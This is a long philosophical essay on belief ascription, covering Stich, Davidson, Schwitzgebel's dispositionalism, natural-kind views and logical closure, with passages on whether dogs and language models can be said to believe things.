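In the 1983 chapter, Fido chases a squirrel down an alley and loses sight of it. A moment later he is at the foot of an oak, craning his neck and barking. If someone asks why, it is natural to answer that he believes the squirrel is up the oak. In this conversation, similarity in causal pattern matters most, and Fido is similar enough to us in that respect. Seeing and smelling the squirrel put him in a state that, combined with his desire to catch it, sends him to the tree.

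A sceptic then suggests that Fido would have done the same if he had been chasing a squirrel-shaped, squirrel-smelling machine, like the mechanical rabbits at dog tracks, and asks whether he knows that squirrels are animals or that animals are different from plants. Once we consider these related beliefs, where Fido is very unlike us, it no longer sounds right to say that he believes there is a squirrel up there. We could invent a word, such as "furrel", for everything that Fido treats as a squirrel. But if he were chasing some other animal that he can't tell from a squirrel, we would have to decide whether he wrongly believes it is a squirrel or rightly believes it is a furrel, and Stich thinks our ordinary ideas about belief don't tell us which.

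Stich concludes that his own earlier verdict was mistaken, as were the plain yes and the plain no. Philosophers who think animals obviously have beliefs have concentrated on conversations like the first, and those who deny it on conversations like the second. If Stich is right, the sceptic's questions changed what it takes for the sentence to be true, so they don't show that the first speaker was wrong.

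Fido's case is better evidence about which beliefs we can ascribe to him than about whether he is a believer. On Stich's analysis, someone who reports Fido's belief claims both that he has a belief and that it is a particular one. The sceptic's questions about squirrels affect only the second claim. Even after hearing them, someone could still think that Fido has states with the causal role of beliefs. Another of Stich's examples bears on whether something is a believer. John Haugeland argued that computer programs (those of his day, at least) don't really understand the texts they answer questions about, because they have no concern about who they are as enduring wholes. Stich says that Haugeland makes this conclusion tempting by concentrating on situations that involve guilt, embarrassment and threats to one's self-image. In those situations, a difference between people and computers that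 is otherwise easy to ignore becomes the most important one.

In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* (2011), Stich calls ordinary talk about beliefs "projective, context sensitive, observer relative" and says that serious science shouldn't welcome it.

### Davidson on surprise

If Davidson is right, no conversation could make the report about Fido true, because anything without a language has no beliefs at all. *Rational Animals* begins with Malcolm's dog, which barks at an oak that happens to be the oldest tree nearby. Davidson can hardly make sense of asking whether the dog believes that the cat went up the oldest tree nearby, although with a person we can easily separate that belief from the belief that the cat went up the oak. He also claims that any one belief requires many others, and he applies this to beliefs about trees. He thinks these points show only that there probably can't be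 much thought without language.

He also grants that we explain and predict what dogs do by talking about their beliefs, and that we have no better practical method. But someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might have no better way to explain a missile's behavior than to say that it wanted to destroy a plane, and they would be wrong even if they were justified in saying so.

His main argument goes further. Roskies reconstructs it like this:

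1. Anything with propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. Anything with beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. Anything with the concept of belief has language.
4. So anything with propositional attitudes has language.

Davidson supports the second premise with an example about surprise. Suppose he believes there is a coin in his pocket, then empties it and finds none. Something could startle him even if he had no beliefs, but to be surprised he has to realise that what he believed was false, and that is a belief about a belief. He claims that a creature can't have any beliefs without having a stock of them, and that any creature with such a stock can be surprised in this way. For the third premise, he argues that having the concept of belief means understanding that a belief can be right or wrong about an objective world. He thinks creatures get this idea by communicating with others about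 a world they share.

Roskies tests the premises against research on children, and the result depends on what "the concept of belief" means. If it means understanding that someone else has a false belief, most developmental psychologists think that children lack it until about the age of four. But two- and three-year-olds already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it is hard to deny that they have beliefs. If they have beliefs without the concept of belief, the second premise is false. Some newer experiments suggest that infants understand false beliefs before they can speak. If they do, the third premise is false, so the argument fails either way.

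Perhaps having the concept requires only understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be, and surprise is the sign of that understanding. Roskies then points to Karen Wynn's experiments with infants as young as five months. Wynn put a toy behind a screen, added a second toy and lowered the screen. The infants looked longer if there was only one toy, which Roskies takes to be surprise without language. I find this less convincing than her first objection, because the infants might have been startled in Davidson's sense, without thinking that they had been wrong.

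The second premise looks weak even without the experiments. A dog that expects a bone in its bowl, finds none and starts looking elsewhere seems to have changed its mind about where the bone is. Davidson gives little reason to think the dog must also have a belief about its earlier belief. Malcolm accepted that a dog can believe something without being aware that it believes it.

Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, gives a milder reading of Davidson's arguments, that they show only that we could never confirm that a creature without language thinks. Suppose Fido belongs to the President of the United States and wags his tail when his owner gets home. We can't tell from his behavior whether he believes that his owner is home or that the President is home, but on this reading he might still have beliefs. This milder view is easier to defend, but it is harder to attribute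 to Davidson because he states his thesis as one about what a creature needs in order to think.

### Is the bar for animals too high?

In *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, Starzak and Newen find the same basic argument in Davidson and in Stich's 1979 paper, which is that we are justified in ascribing beliefs to animals only if we are justified in ascribing specific beliefs to them, and we never are. Starzak and Newen reject both premises. They think the argument relies on an over-intellectualised picture of human belief, which holds animals to a standard that people often don't meet either.

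No two people have exactly the same network of beliefs, but we still say what other people believe. When Davy comes home in tears from his first day at school, his mother might tell his father that Davy thinks Ms Sanchez is too strict. Her explanation accounts for the tears even if Davy doesn't know his teacher's name. Starzak and Newen add that the beliefs that guide human action are often coarse and unspoken, and that putting them into words distorts them. So a report of what a dog believes only has to be close enough to explain what the dog does.

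They also argue that we can find out whether an animal has beliefs before we know what it believes. Some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest when they smell oleic acid, and anyone who knows that an ant has smelled it can predict what the ant will do. The piping plover, a bird that pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, is more flexible. It can learn which people are dangerous, but it uses what it learns only to decide when to fake the injury. Beliefs don't have a fixed use like this. The belief that the sun is shining may send Harry to the beach if he wants a tan, or keep him at home if he is worried about skin cancer.

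In their own account, a subject has beliefs if it has states that meet three conditions:

- The states carry information, are sufficiently independent of any particular motive, and can combine with other information and with different desires.
- They have some internal structure, typically with parts that stand for things such as objects and properties.
- The subject is sensitive to new information, can sort it into categories, and adjusts the states in the light of it.

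Starzak and Newen apply this to rats in an eight-armed maze. The rats can learn that if one arm has ordinary food in the morning, another will have chocolate at midday. Starzak and Newen count this as a belief because the rats combine information about food, place and time, and can quickly reorganise it when the arrangement changes. States can also be more or less belief-like, even within one animal. A vervet monkey's representations of eagles, snakes and leopards each lead to a particular way of escaping, whereas it uses what it knows about social relations for many purposes.

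This reply is stronger against Stich's paper than against Davidson. It gives good reasons to doubt that a belief must have content that can be stated exactly, a requirement Stich himself doubted. It also answers Davidson's demand for a dense network of beliefs, by treating the network's richness as a matter of degree. But it doesn't address his argument about surprise, so the case against that argument rests on objections like Roskies's.

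Starzak and Newen explain the meaning of belief reports much as Stich did in 1983. They say that we use a report to mark sufficient similarity in whatever dispositions matter in the context, but they also think that every report is implicitly relative to the kind of subject it is about. When we say that a three-year-old believes Uncle Bob is coming tomorrow, we don't mean that she could define "uncle". On this view, "believes" works rather like "tall" when we mean "tall for a jockey" but leave "for a jockey" unsaid. The sceptic's questions about Fido would then be largely irrelevant, because nobody expects a dog to know that squirrels are animals. Stich's account better explains why those questions make people hesitate.

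### A subject that shares our sentences

It is easy to find a sentence for a language model's belief, because the model itself outputs "Paris is the capital of France", along with much of what a person might add about France and about capitals. If those outputs are a guide to its surrounding beliefs, the model is far closer to us in that respect than Fido is, or than Mrs T was in her last weeks. The causes and effects of its states are much less like ours, since a text-only model has never seen a city and can't walk around one.

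Reference is harder to judge. In the 1983 chapter, Stich borrows an example from Fodor about two computer programs, one simulating the Six Day War and the other a game of chess. The two could run identically inside the machine, step by step, though this is unlikely. Nothing about their internal workings would then show whether a symbol stood for a tank division or a pawn. Stich concludes that to assign content to a subject's states, we have to know how the subject is "embedded in the world", including the history of its concepts and the practices of its linguistic community. A language model's use of "Paris" has a history that goes back through its training text to people who had been there. Most people who talk about Ouagadougou have never been there either, and their use of the name depends on a similar chain. Stich's account leaves open whether training on text continues such a chain,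 as learning a name from another person does.

His account does help with Ana's explanation of why her agent searched for hotels in Paris. Her question is mostly about how the model's state affects its searches and plans, and in that respect the state is much like the one that leads her to say "Paris is the capital". If the conversation were about what the model knows of Paris from experience, the same report would probably fail. Starzak and Newen's idea that reports are relative to a kind of subject is less useful here, because most people know roughly what to expect of a dog or a three-year-old but have no settled idea of what is normal for a language model.

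## Belief as a family-resemblance concept

Philosophers who ask what belief requires usually hope to find something that all beliefs have in common. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that many ordinary concepts have no such feature, and his best-known example was games. Chess takes skill and has a winner, but ring-a-ring-a-roses takes almost no skill, and a child throwing a ball at a wall isn't competing with anyone. Card games resemble board games in some ways and ball games in others. Wittgenstein compared these overlapping similarities to the resemblances within a family, where two sisters may have the same nose and one of them may walk like her uncle, though no feature is common to the whole family. Concepts of this kind are called family-resemblance concepts, and people can use them well without a definition.

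Belief may be a family-resemblance concept. If a woman believes that there is beer in her fridge, the belief normally guides what she does, responds to what she perceives, supports inferences, gives way to contrary evidence and lasts for some time. She would also say so if asked, and the belief feels true to her when she thinks about it. These seven features usually occur together in adults, but something can lack one of them and still seem to be a belief. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, a driver knows exactly when to turn the wheel to get into her driveway but can't put it into words. Galen Strawson imagined creatures that have beliefs about the weather but are by nature unable to act on them. Someone who hears a crash may believe for only a second that a shelf has fallen.

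The philosopher Brian Clack thinks one of the seven, giving way to evidence, is necessary for belief. He concludes that so-called religious beliefs are really "belief-like imaginings", because experience has too little effect on them. Burley, in *Is There Such a Thing as Religious Belief?*, replies that Clack is stipulating a narrower meaning for "belief" than the word has in actual use. Wittgenstein had also noticed that religious people will stake their lives on convictions whose evidence is weak by everyday standards, but he still called these convictions beliefs.

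The anthropologist Rodney Needham, who drew on Wittgenstein's later work, reached a much more sceptical conclusion in 1972. As Burley reports, Needham thought that the concept of belief was a "contrivance" of particular cultures, and too fragmentary to reveal much about people's inner lives. If he was right, there is little point in asking whether a dog or a machine has beliefs, because the question is hardly clear enough to ask about people. *Belief and religious 'belief'* (2019) defends a more moderate version of his thesis, which casts doubt only on whether religious practices meet the criteria for ascribing belief, and not on everyday beliefs, such as those about fridges.

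A concept can be useful even if its instances share no common feature, as "game" shows. A concept's origin is also a poor guide to where it applies. Burley points out that people can see from a dog's behaviour that it believes its master is at the door, whether or not the dog has any concept of belief. Lanman (2020), an anthropologist of religion, accepts that Western assumptions about religious belief often fail elsewhere, but thinks that dropping "belief" would mean ignoring real psychological phenomena that overlap with the everyday notion. These replies work best if the features of belief tend to go together. For example, someone who learns that a colleague believes the meeting is at noon can predict what he will say, when he will arrive and what would surprise him.

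### Schwitzgebel's dispositional profiles

In Schwitzgebel's theory, to believe something is to match a cluster of dispositions, which he calls the belief's stereotype. The dispositions come in three kinds. For the belief that there is beer in the fridge, the behavioural ones include going to the fridge for a beer and offering one to a thirsty guest. Phenomenal dispositions are tendencies to have conscious experiences, such as surprise at finding the shelf empty. Cognitive dispositions are tendencies to enter other mental states, for example by concluding that there is beer in the house.

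No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for a belief. Even inwardly assenting to a sentence isn't enough, because people sometimes assent to sentences they don't understand. Some failures to match the stereotype are excusable. Joe may believe there is beer in his fridge but deny it because he is stingy, or keep quiet because speaking would set off a bomb, and neither counts against his having the belief. When nothing excuses the failure, how much it matters depends on the conversation. A child revising for a test remembers that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but isn't sure whether Pilgrims were refugees, warriors or Native Americans. Schwitzgebel would say she believes it in a conversation about how well she is likely to score on a quiz about dates, but not in some other conversations. He adds that her mental state is the same throughout, so this is contextualism,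 not subject-sensitivism.

Some people fit the stereotype for a belief too unevenly for us to say simply that they have it or lack it. Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it to her husband and disapproves of a friend's parenting because the friend's daughter uses drugs. But she is afraid when her son slouches in late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she tells her therapist that he smokes. A credence of 0.6 would misdescribe her, since she is confident in both directions at different times. Saying that her belief changes with her situation leaves open what she believes while she is busy with a client's account and not thinking about her son. Schwitzgebel holds that she is in between believing and not believing. Once someone has described how she would act, think and feel in each situation, there is nothing further to find out about what she "really" believes.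 Personality traits seem to work the same way. A man who is talkative at work and silent at parties needn't have a hidden nature that determines whether he is an extravert.

This makes the theory a form of superficialism, the view that a subject's beliefs depend entirely on a set of comparatively obvious facts about it. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, defends it with two imaginary cases. In the first, a future brain scanner finds the sentence "giraffes are born six feet tall" stored in Andi's head in a language of thought, where a representationalist would expect her beliefs to be. But Andi would guess three feet if asked, and would be astonished to hear a zookeeper say six, so it seems wrong to say she believes the sentence. In the second, aliens arrive who trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, daydream about taking molybdenum home and feel pleasure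 when they get some. It seems right to say they value molybdenum over gold, even before anyone knows what is inside them, and even if they turn out to be solid balsa wood.

If this is correct, a language model's internal architecture matters to whether it believes anything only as a cause of its dispositions. Outward behaviour still doesn't settle the question, because Schwitzgebel counts conscious experience as part of the surface. He therefore introduced belief\* for systems that may have no conscious experience.

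Much like Starzak and Newen, he thinks that people who ascribe beliefs to dogs tacitly ignore the part of the stereotype that involves language, which misleads nobody. Ascribing beliefs to a language model would mean ignoring the parts that involve a body and conscious experience. This could easily mislead listeners, because in their experience anything that talks has both.

### Weights and thresholds

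Schwitzgebel says that ascribing a belief becomes more appropriate as the subject has more of the dispositions, and more of the central ones, and he leaves the rest to judgement. A weighted sum, like the one for Stich's three kinds of similarity, makes the role of context easier to see. Let fᵢ(S, p) be a number from 0 to 1 for how fully subject S has feature i with respect to the proposition p. A context c supplies a weight wᵢ(c) for each feature, with the weights adding up to 1, and a threshold t(c). Then "S believes that p" is true in c if and only if

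w₁(c)f₁(S, p) + w₂(c)f₂(S, p) + … + w₇(c)f₇(S, p) ≥ t(c)

Suppose we ask whether a dog believes that the cat is up the oak, whether a text-only language model believes that Paris is the capital of France, and whether a person believes that there is beer in the fridge. In a conversation about a chase, people want to know where the subject will go and what would redirect it. At a library desk, they want to know what the subject will tell them and what conclusions it will draw. All the numbers below are invented.

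| Feature | Dog | Language model | Person | Chase weights | Library weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guides action | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Responds to perception | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Supports inference | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Gives way to evidence | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Lasts over time | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Is avowed | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
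| Feels true | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| **Total, chase weights** | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.92 | | |
| **Total, library weights** | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.93 | | |

The dog's total for the chase, for example, is 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.00 × 0.0 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.76. If the threshold is 0.6 in both conversations, the dog counts as believing during the chase and the model doesn't, while at the library desk the model counts as believing and the dog doesn't. The person scores well above the threshold in both, so the change in weights is seldom noticeable in conversations about people.

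Changing the threshold alone could not produce this reversal. With the chase weights, the dog meets any threshold that the model meets, and with the library weights, the model meets any threshold that the dog meets. As with standards built from different conditions, neither standard is stricter than the other, so "loose" and "strict" have a clear meaning only while the weights stay fixed. Someone who says that language models meet a "low bar" for belief and dogs a "higher" one has probably already chosen the weights.

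A context can also make a feature necessary for belief even if it isn't necessary in general. If a feature's weight is greater than 1 − t, a subject that lacks it entirely can't reach the threshold t, whatever its other scores. Suppose Ben, who cared about the model's sincerity, gives a weight of 0.5 to asserting things in order to inform, and keeps the threshold at 0.6. A model that never does this can score at most 0.5, so he can truly say that it doesn't believe what it outputs. In conversations where assertion hardly matters, he can still agree that a dog has beliefs.

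Whether any context may set a weight to zero is more controversial. The library example gives zero weight to whether the proposition feels true, but Schwitzgebel regards experience as too important to leave out of full belief. If every conversation had to give this feeling a weight of at least 0.3, and the other library weights shrank in proportion, the model's total would fall from 0.71 to 0.50, below the threshold. This assumes that the model has no experiences, which is disputed. Yet Schwitzgebel admits that people often care much more about behaviour than about inner life, and he does not strongly object to defending a purely behavioural superficialism on practical grounds.

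A total score also doesn't show how a subject reached it. Geraldine and a mother who is merely unsure might both score 0.5 for the belief that their sons smoke, but predicting what either will do next requires knowing which she is. For cases near the threshold, describing the pattern of dispositions, as Schwitzgebel advises, is better than giving a verdict.

### Printers, thermostats and the limits on the weights

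An office printer could score implausibly high on this scheme. It reliably stops when its sensor registers an empty tray and starts again when someone adds paper. If that earns full marks for guiding action, responding to perception and giving way to evidence, its total with the chase weights is 0.35 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.80, which is higher than the dog's. A thermostat would do about as well with the proposition that the room is cold.

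The mistake is in the scores. On Schwitzgebel's account, the stereotype for a belief is open-ended and includes what the subject would do in many situations and with many different desires. The printer only stops and lights a signal. Scores that measured this breadth might give it 0.1 for guiding action, 0.2 for responding to perception and 0.1 for revision in response to evidence, for a total of 0.11.

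But breadth won't exclude the printer if a conversation can put all the weight on the one thing the printer does, which is stop. Jones's condition had the same problem. The weights therefore need a limit, and one is the shared stereotype of belief, which Schwitzgebel takes by default from the judgements of well-educated English speakers. Speakers can stress some parts of the stereotype more than others, but a speaker who treated stopping as all there is to believing that the tray is empty would no longer be talking about belief.

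The purpose of the concept also limits how the dispositions can be weighted. Schwitzgebel observes that the stereotypes would have little purpose if most people were like Geraldine, because ascribing a belief is useful when having some of the dispositions makes the others likely. If we learn that a new colleague thinks the tray is empty, we can expect many things of her, whereas learning that the printer "thinks" so tells us only about the stopping and the signal, which we already knew about. A weighting that depends on one narrow response therefore makes the word much less useful. This is a reason not to say that the printer has the belief, but it does not set an exact minimum, and it may give no clear answer for some simple robots or insects.

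The features of belief may occur together for different reasons in different kinds of subject. Zawidzki suggests two possible reasons in *Locating Belief on the Spectrum of Existence*. Following Dennett, he proposes that natural selection tends to produce well-designed animals, whose behaviour makes sense as the rational pursuit of goals. He also proposes, following Robert Brandom, that people who use language to coordinate hold one another to what their statements imply. Someone who says the bridge is out and then drives towards it will have to explain herself. Programmers do for a chess program what natural selection does for animals, and a human opponent does best to assume that the program knows where the pieces are and wants to win.

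A language model got its features from training that rewarded predicting text and, later, producing replies that people rated highly, not from evolution in a physical environment or a lifetime of answering for its words. Avowing a proposition might therefore be much weaker evidence of the other features of belief in a model than in a person. If the scores are right, anyone who uses the library weights can truly say that the model believes Paris is the capital, but they shouldn't infer that it will act on the proposition or hold on to it under pressure.

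### Belief as a natural kind

Water is a natural kind. Its samples share a chemical structure, which explains why they behave alike, and a clear liquid with a different structure wouldn't be water even if a thirsty person had good reason to call it that. If belief is like water, then the clusters of features that people notice are only symptoms of it, and what counts as a belief doesn't change when people in a conversation care about some symptoms more than others.

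Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, defend a view of this kind. They combine Fodor's sort of representationalism with psychofunctionalism, so that psychological laws about how people acquire, store and change beliefs determine which stored representations are beliefs. They cite an old experiment in which people told to make a pile of spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to make a pile of cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts. Both instructions pick out the same cards. The difference makes sense if people given the negative instruction store a more complicated representation of the task and have to translate each card into its terms. A dispositionalist who says that one group is disposed to sort slowly restates the result without explaining it.

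They also appeal to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had subjects turn knobs pointlessly, then asked them to tell the next participants that it had been fun. Those paid $1 for this lie later said they had enjoyed the task more than those paid $20. On the usual explanation, $20 was a good enough reason to lie, but the $1 group had to believe the task hadn't been so dull to keep thinking well of themselves. Common sense would hardly have predicted that the smaller payment would change more minds. But this law may be less secure than Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest. When Vaidis and colleagues repeated a related experiment in many laboratories in 2024, people who freely chose to argue against their own view changed their attitudes no more than those told to do so.

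This theory can account for Geraldine. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that the mind keeps beliefs in separate stores, which can contradict each other and are used by different processes. On their view, Geraldine believes both that her son smokes and that he doesn't, even while she is working on her client's account. Hearing about other teenagers' drug use activates both beliefs, and she relieves the resulting discomfort by judging her friend harshly. They also think it is an empirical question whether someone who believes that there are eight planets has stored the belief that there are fewer than 127. Other things being equal, people should take longer to confirm what they have to infer than what they have stored.

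*The Lower Bounds of Belief*, an abstract for a 2026 conference talk, applies the natural-kind view to animals and proposes two criteria for belief. At least some of the animal's representations must have a language-like structure, and the animal must form, store and update them in ways similar to humans. The abstract argues that a vast number of species probably qualify, citing evidence of logical inference in several species and of dissonance effects in others. The lower limit is fuzzy because a species could have only some of the relevant capacities. This fuzziness is different from dependence on context, because if honeybees are a borderline case, they are borderline in every conversation.

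Starting from humans can seem chauvinistic, since an animal or machine with a different design might do everything that matters for belief. *The Lower Bounds of Belief* answers that humans are just the best-understood example, and that further research may broaden the account. Schwitzgebel doubts that such research could tell us about belief in general. He imagines two friends who both find plaid dungarees hideous, and act, reason and feel alike about them, but only one of whom has ordinary human architecture. A theorist who ties belief to that architecture would say that this friend believes the dungarees are hideous and the other only "schmelieves" it. People would soon want a word for what the two friends share, and he thinks "believe" is already that word.

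Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that beliefs, unlike dispositions, cause behaviour. A glass doesn't break from fragility alone, because something has to hit it. In the mind, they think the triggering event is the activation of a representation. Schwitzgebel points out that "the glass broke because it was fragile" is still a good explanation, and that saying someone acted "because" of a belief may be the same sort of explanation. That lets us keep talking about beliefs in the everyday way, but it doesn't explain the card-sorting result, so psychologists will still need something like stored representations.

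The experiments are good evidence that people have such representations, but weaker evidence that "believes" refers to them, because the word might work like "extravert" rather than "water". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum concede that their theory fits badly with ordinary judgements about who believes what, and suggest that those judgements may be superficial even though belief isn't. Krzysztof Posłajko, whose book *Unreal Beliefs* Zawidzki discusses, argues that cognitive science doesn't support treating belief as a single natural kind, since psychologists use different criteria for detecting beliefs and may be studying several different mechanisms. Zawidzki answers that a kind can be natural without any shared inner mechanism. His example is money. Coins and bank balances have little in common physically, but economists can make surprising and reliable predictions about them. Belief could be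 a natural kind in that sense and still be as superficial as Schwitzgebel thinks.

Curry (2023), in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, thinks both sides are right about different things. Ordinary people who ascribe beliefs are interested in a subject's overall pattern of activity, while some cognitive scientists use the same word for inner states that produce behaviour. Curry says his cats were meowing at 7:28 one evening because they believed it was dinner time, although dinner wasn't until nine. He can say this without knowing whether a cat's brain contains anything with the structure of a sentence. If he is right, weights that shift with the conversation could still be right for the everyday use of "believes". They wouldn't settle whether a cat, or the model in Ana's agent, has the inner states that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe. Researchers would have to find that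 out by studying how the cat or model stores and updates information.

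## Logical closure as a standard for belief

Beliefs usually support inference. The most demanding version of this feature is logical closure, which requires a subject to believe everything that follows logically from its beliefs. Language models sometimes accept two premises and then get the obvious conclusion wrong. Someone who treats closure as part of the standard for belief might conclude that models don't believe the premises either.

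### What closure requires

Hannes Leitgeb's *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability* lists the two parts of closure separately. Here, Bel(Y) means "the subject believes Y", and propositions are treated as sets of possible worlds. Y ⊆ Z means that Z is true in every world where Y is true, so Z follows from Y.

- Closure under one premise: if Bel(Y) and Y ⊆ Z, then Bel(Z).
- Closure under conjunction: if Bel(Y) and Bel(Z), then Bel(Y ∩ Z).

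Under single-premise closure, a subject believes whatever follows from any one of its beliefs, so if it believes the cat is up the oak, it also believes the cat is up a tree. Under closure under conjunction, a subject that believes two propositions separately also believes that both are true. A subject that meets both conditions is closed under several premises, because it believes the conjunction of its premises and therefore whatever follows from that conjunction. If there are finitely many propositions, such a subject has one strongest belief and believes exactly what follows from it.

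Consistency is a different condition from closure. Suppose a detective believes that either the butler or the gardener did it, and that the gardener didn't. If she also believes that the butler didn't, her beliefs are inconsistent. If she has no opinion about the butler, her beliefs are consistent, because they could all be true. But they aren't closed, because they imply that the butler did it and she doesn't believe that.

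Clarke, in *Preface Writers Are Consistent*, gives a reason for wanting rational people to meet both conditions. A valid argument puts pressure on anyone who accepts its premises to accept its conclusion, and this is hard to explain if a rational person may accept the premises and reject the conclusion. He finds the simpler point that inconsistent beliefs can't all be true less persuasive. In a game he borrows from Richard Foley, nine of ten cups hide a pea, and a player wins $1 for each correct guess and loses $1 for each wrong one. The best strategy is to guess "pea" every time, which guarantees one mistake and a profit of $8.

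A much weaker standard requires only that the subject can draw a consequence when prompted. The detective may never have put her two beliefs together, but if a colleague mentions both in one sentence, she will probably say at once that it was the butler.

### Why nobody's beliefs are closed

In 1962 Jaakko Hintikka proposed that "S believes that p" is true if and only if p follows from all of S's beliefs taken together. On the possible-worlds picture, a mathematical truth holds in every world, so it follows from any belief. On this account, anyone who believes there is beer in the fridge also believes Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians about 350 years to prove. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience, and it arises even if people are only required to believe what follows from each of their beliefs taken singly.

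Logical closure has even less plausible results when a believer makes mistakes. In *Belief or consequences*, Tancredi and Sharvit (2022) imagine that Mary writes "2 + 2 = 1 + 4" and "1 + 4 = 7" on a test. No possible world fits her second answer, so the set of worlds that fit all her beliefs is empty, and the empty set is a subset of every proposition. On Hintikka's analysis, Mary therefore believes every proposition. She believes that the square root of −1, raised to the power of itself, is a real number, and also that it is an imaginary number, although she has never heard of real or imaginary numbers.

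Tancredi and Sharvit propose instead that a belief report is true if the person judging it could accept some of the subject's beliefs for the sake of argument, add some of their own if necessary, and infer the reported proposition. "Mary believes that 2 + 2 = 7" is true because 2 + 2 = 7 follows from her two answers. "Mary believes that 2 + 2 = 5" can also be true, because the judge knows that 1 + 4 = 5 and can combine this with her first answer. Mary needn't have drawn either conclusion herself, since the judge makes the inference. What she counts as believing therefore depends partly on what the judge believes.

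Full closure would be just as hard to achieve if beliefs were sentences in the head rather than sets of worlds. "There is beer in the fridge" entails "there is beer in the fridge or Napoleon was a dentist", and any other sentence could follow the "or", so a subject whose beliefs were closed would have infinitely many. Most of them would take longer than a lifetime to state. Even implicit belief, as representationalists understand it, covers only what a subject can derive quickly. If having beliefs strictly required full closure, no human would have any. Clarke treats even consistency as a condition only on ideal rationality, because people have too many beliefs to check them all against one another.

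### Lotteries and long books

According to the Lockean thesis, believing p is having a credence in p above some threshold. On this view, belief is closed under single-premise entailment for someone who never makes a mistake in logic, because whatever follows from a proposition is at least as probable as the proposition itself. But even that person's beliefs may not be closed under conjunction, because a conjunction can be less probable than each of its parts and so fall below the threshold when they don't.

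In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, the credence that ticket 1 will lose should be 0.999. If the threshold is 0.985, a Lockean subject believes that ticket 1 will lose, and she believes the same about each of the other tickets. Her credence that the first 15 tickets will all lose is 0.985, which isn't above the threshold, so she doesn't believe that, and her beliefs are not closed. They are also inconsistent, because she is certain that one of the 1,000 tickets will win.

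Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because it recurs for any threshold t below 1 in a lottery with more than 1/(1 − t) tickets. For a threshold of 0.9999, that means more than 10,000 tickets. Weatherson mentions that the threshold might depend on the subject's situation, on the person ascribing the belief, or on the person evaluating the ascription, but the problem recurs whichever of these it depends on.

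David Makinson described a similar problem about books in 1965. In Clarke's version, Jennifer has carefully researched every claim in her history book and believes each one, but says in the preface that she is bound to have made some mistakes. Suppose her credence in each claim is 0.99, the claims are independent, and the threshold for belief is 0.95. The probability that n claims are all true is then 0.99ⁿ.

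| Claims in the book | Credence that all are true | Credence that at least one is false | What Jennifer believes, besides each claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.951 | 0.049 | That all the claims are true |
| 6 | 0.941 | 0.059 | Neither that all are true nor that one is false |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.634 | Neither that all are true nor that one is false |
| 300 | 0.049 | 0.951 | That at least one claim is false |

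Closure fails at the sixth claim. Her beliefs remain consistent in a book of 100 claims, but not in one of 300.

### Accepting the failure

John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre think everyday belief is not closed in this way. In *Belief is weak* (2016), they argue that believing something requires only thinking it likely, while asserting it requires something closer to complete confidence. "William thinks it's raining, but he's not sure" is an ordinary thing to say. They also point out that "I don't believe it will rain" usually conveys "I believe it won't". Words for weak attitudes tend to work like this. "It's not likely to rain" suggests that it is likely to stay dry, but "I'm not certain it will rain" doesn't suggest that the speaker is certain it won't.

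If they are right, closure fails in cases much simpler than Jennifer's book. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.7 today and 0.7 tomorrow, and the two are independent. A forecaster can believe that it will rain today and that it will rain tomorrow, but she needn't believe that it will rain on both days, because the chance of that is 0.49. But it sounds wrong to say, "She believes it will rain today and she believes it will rain tomorrow, but she doesn't believe it will rain on both days." Clarke argues in *Strong Belief is Ordinary* that the everyday concept of belief is stronger than the three authors claim.

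An example from Ben Holguín suggests that the question under discussion also matters. James Bond is in London with probability 0.4, in Munich with probability 0.3 and in Berlin with probability 0.3. It is reasonable to answer "I think he's in Germany" when asked which country Bond is in, and "I think he's in London" when asked which city. But nobody would sensibly say "I think he's in London and he's in Germany". People's beliefs seem to satisfy closure when they answer a single question, but not when answers to different questions are combined.

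### How context can restore closure

Clarke's formal model of subject-sensitivism builds this in. He represents a person's overall state as a set of possible worlds, ordered by how plausible she finds them, and represents a context as the set C of worlds that she is taking seriously. Then:

S believes p in C if and only if p is true in all the worlds in C that S finds most plausible.

If p and q are each true in all those worlds, so are their conjunction and everything that follows from it. Beliefs within one context are therefore logically closed. Clarke also identifies belief with a credence of 1, and holds that credences change with the context. While Jennifer is writing a chapter, she considers other ways history might have gone but ignores the possibility that she has made the sort of slip every historian makes. She then has a credence of 1 in each of her 100 claims and in their conjunction.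 When she writes the preface, she takes such slips seriously. Her credence in each claim is now 0.99, so she believes only that each is very probably true. She never believes, in any one context, both that all her claims are true and that one of them is false.

Clarke defends this with an imaginary exchange after a lecture. Professor Socrates accuses Jennifer of arrogance, because she stands by all her claims and so must think she has made no mistakes. The accusation seems absurd, and Clarke thinks this is because her claims were never meant to rule out the possibility that she had made a mistake somewhere. But Jennifer also tells the professor that she believes each claim "about as strongly as I believe anything". They are already discussing her fallibility when she says this, so on Clarke's model she no longer believes any of the claims outright.

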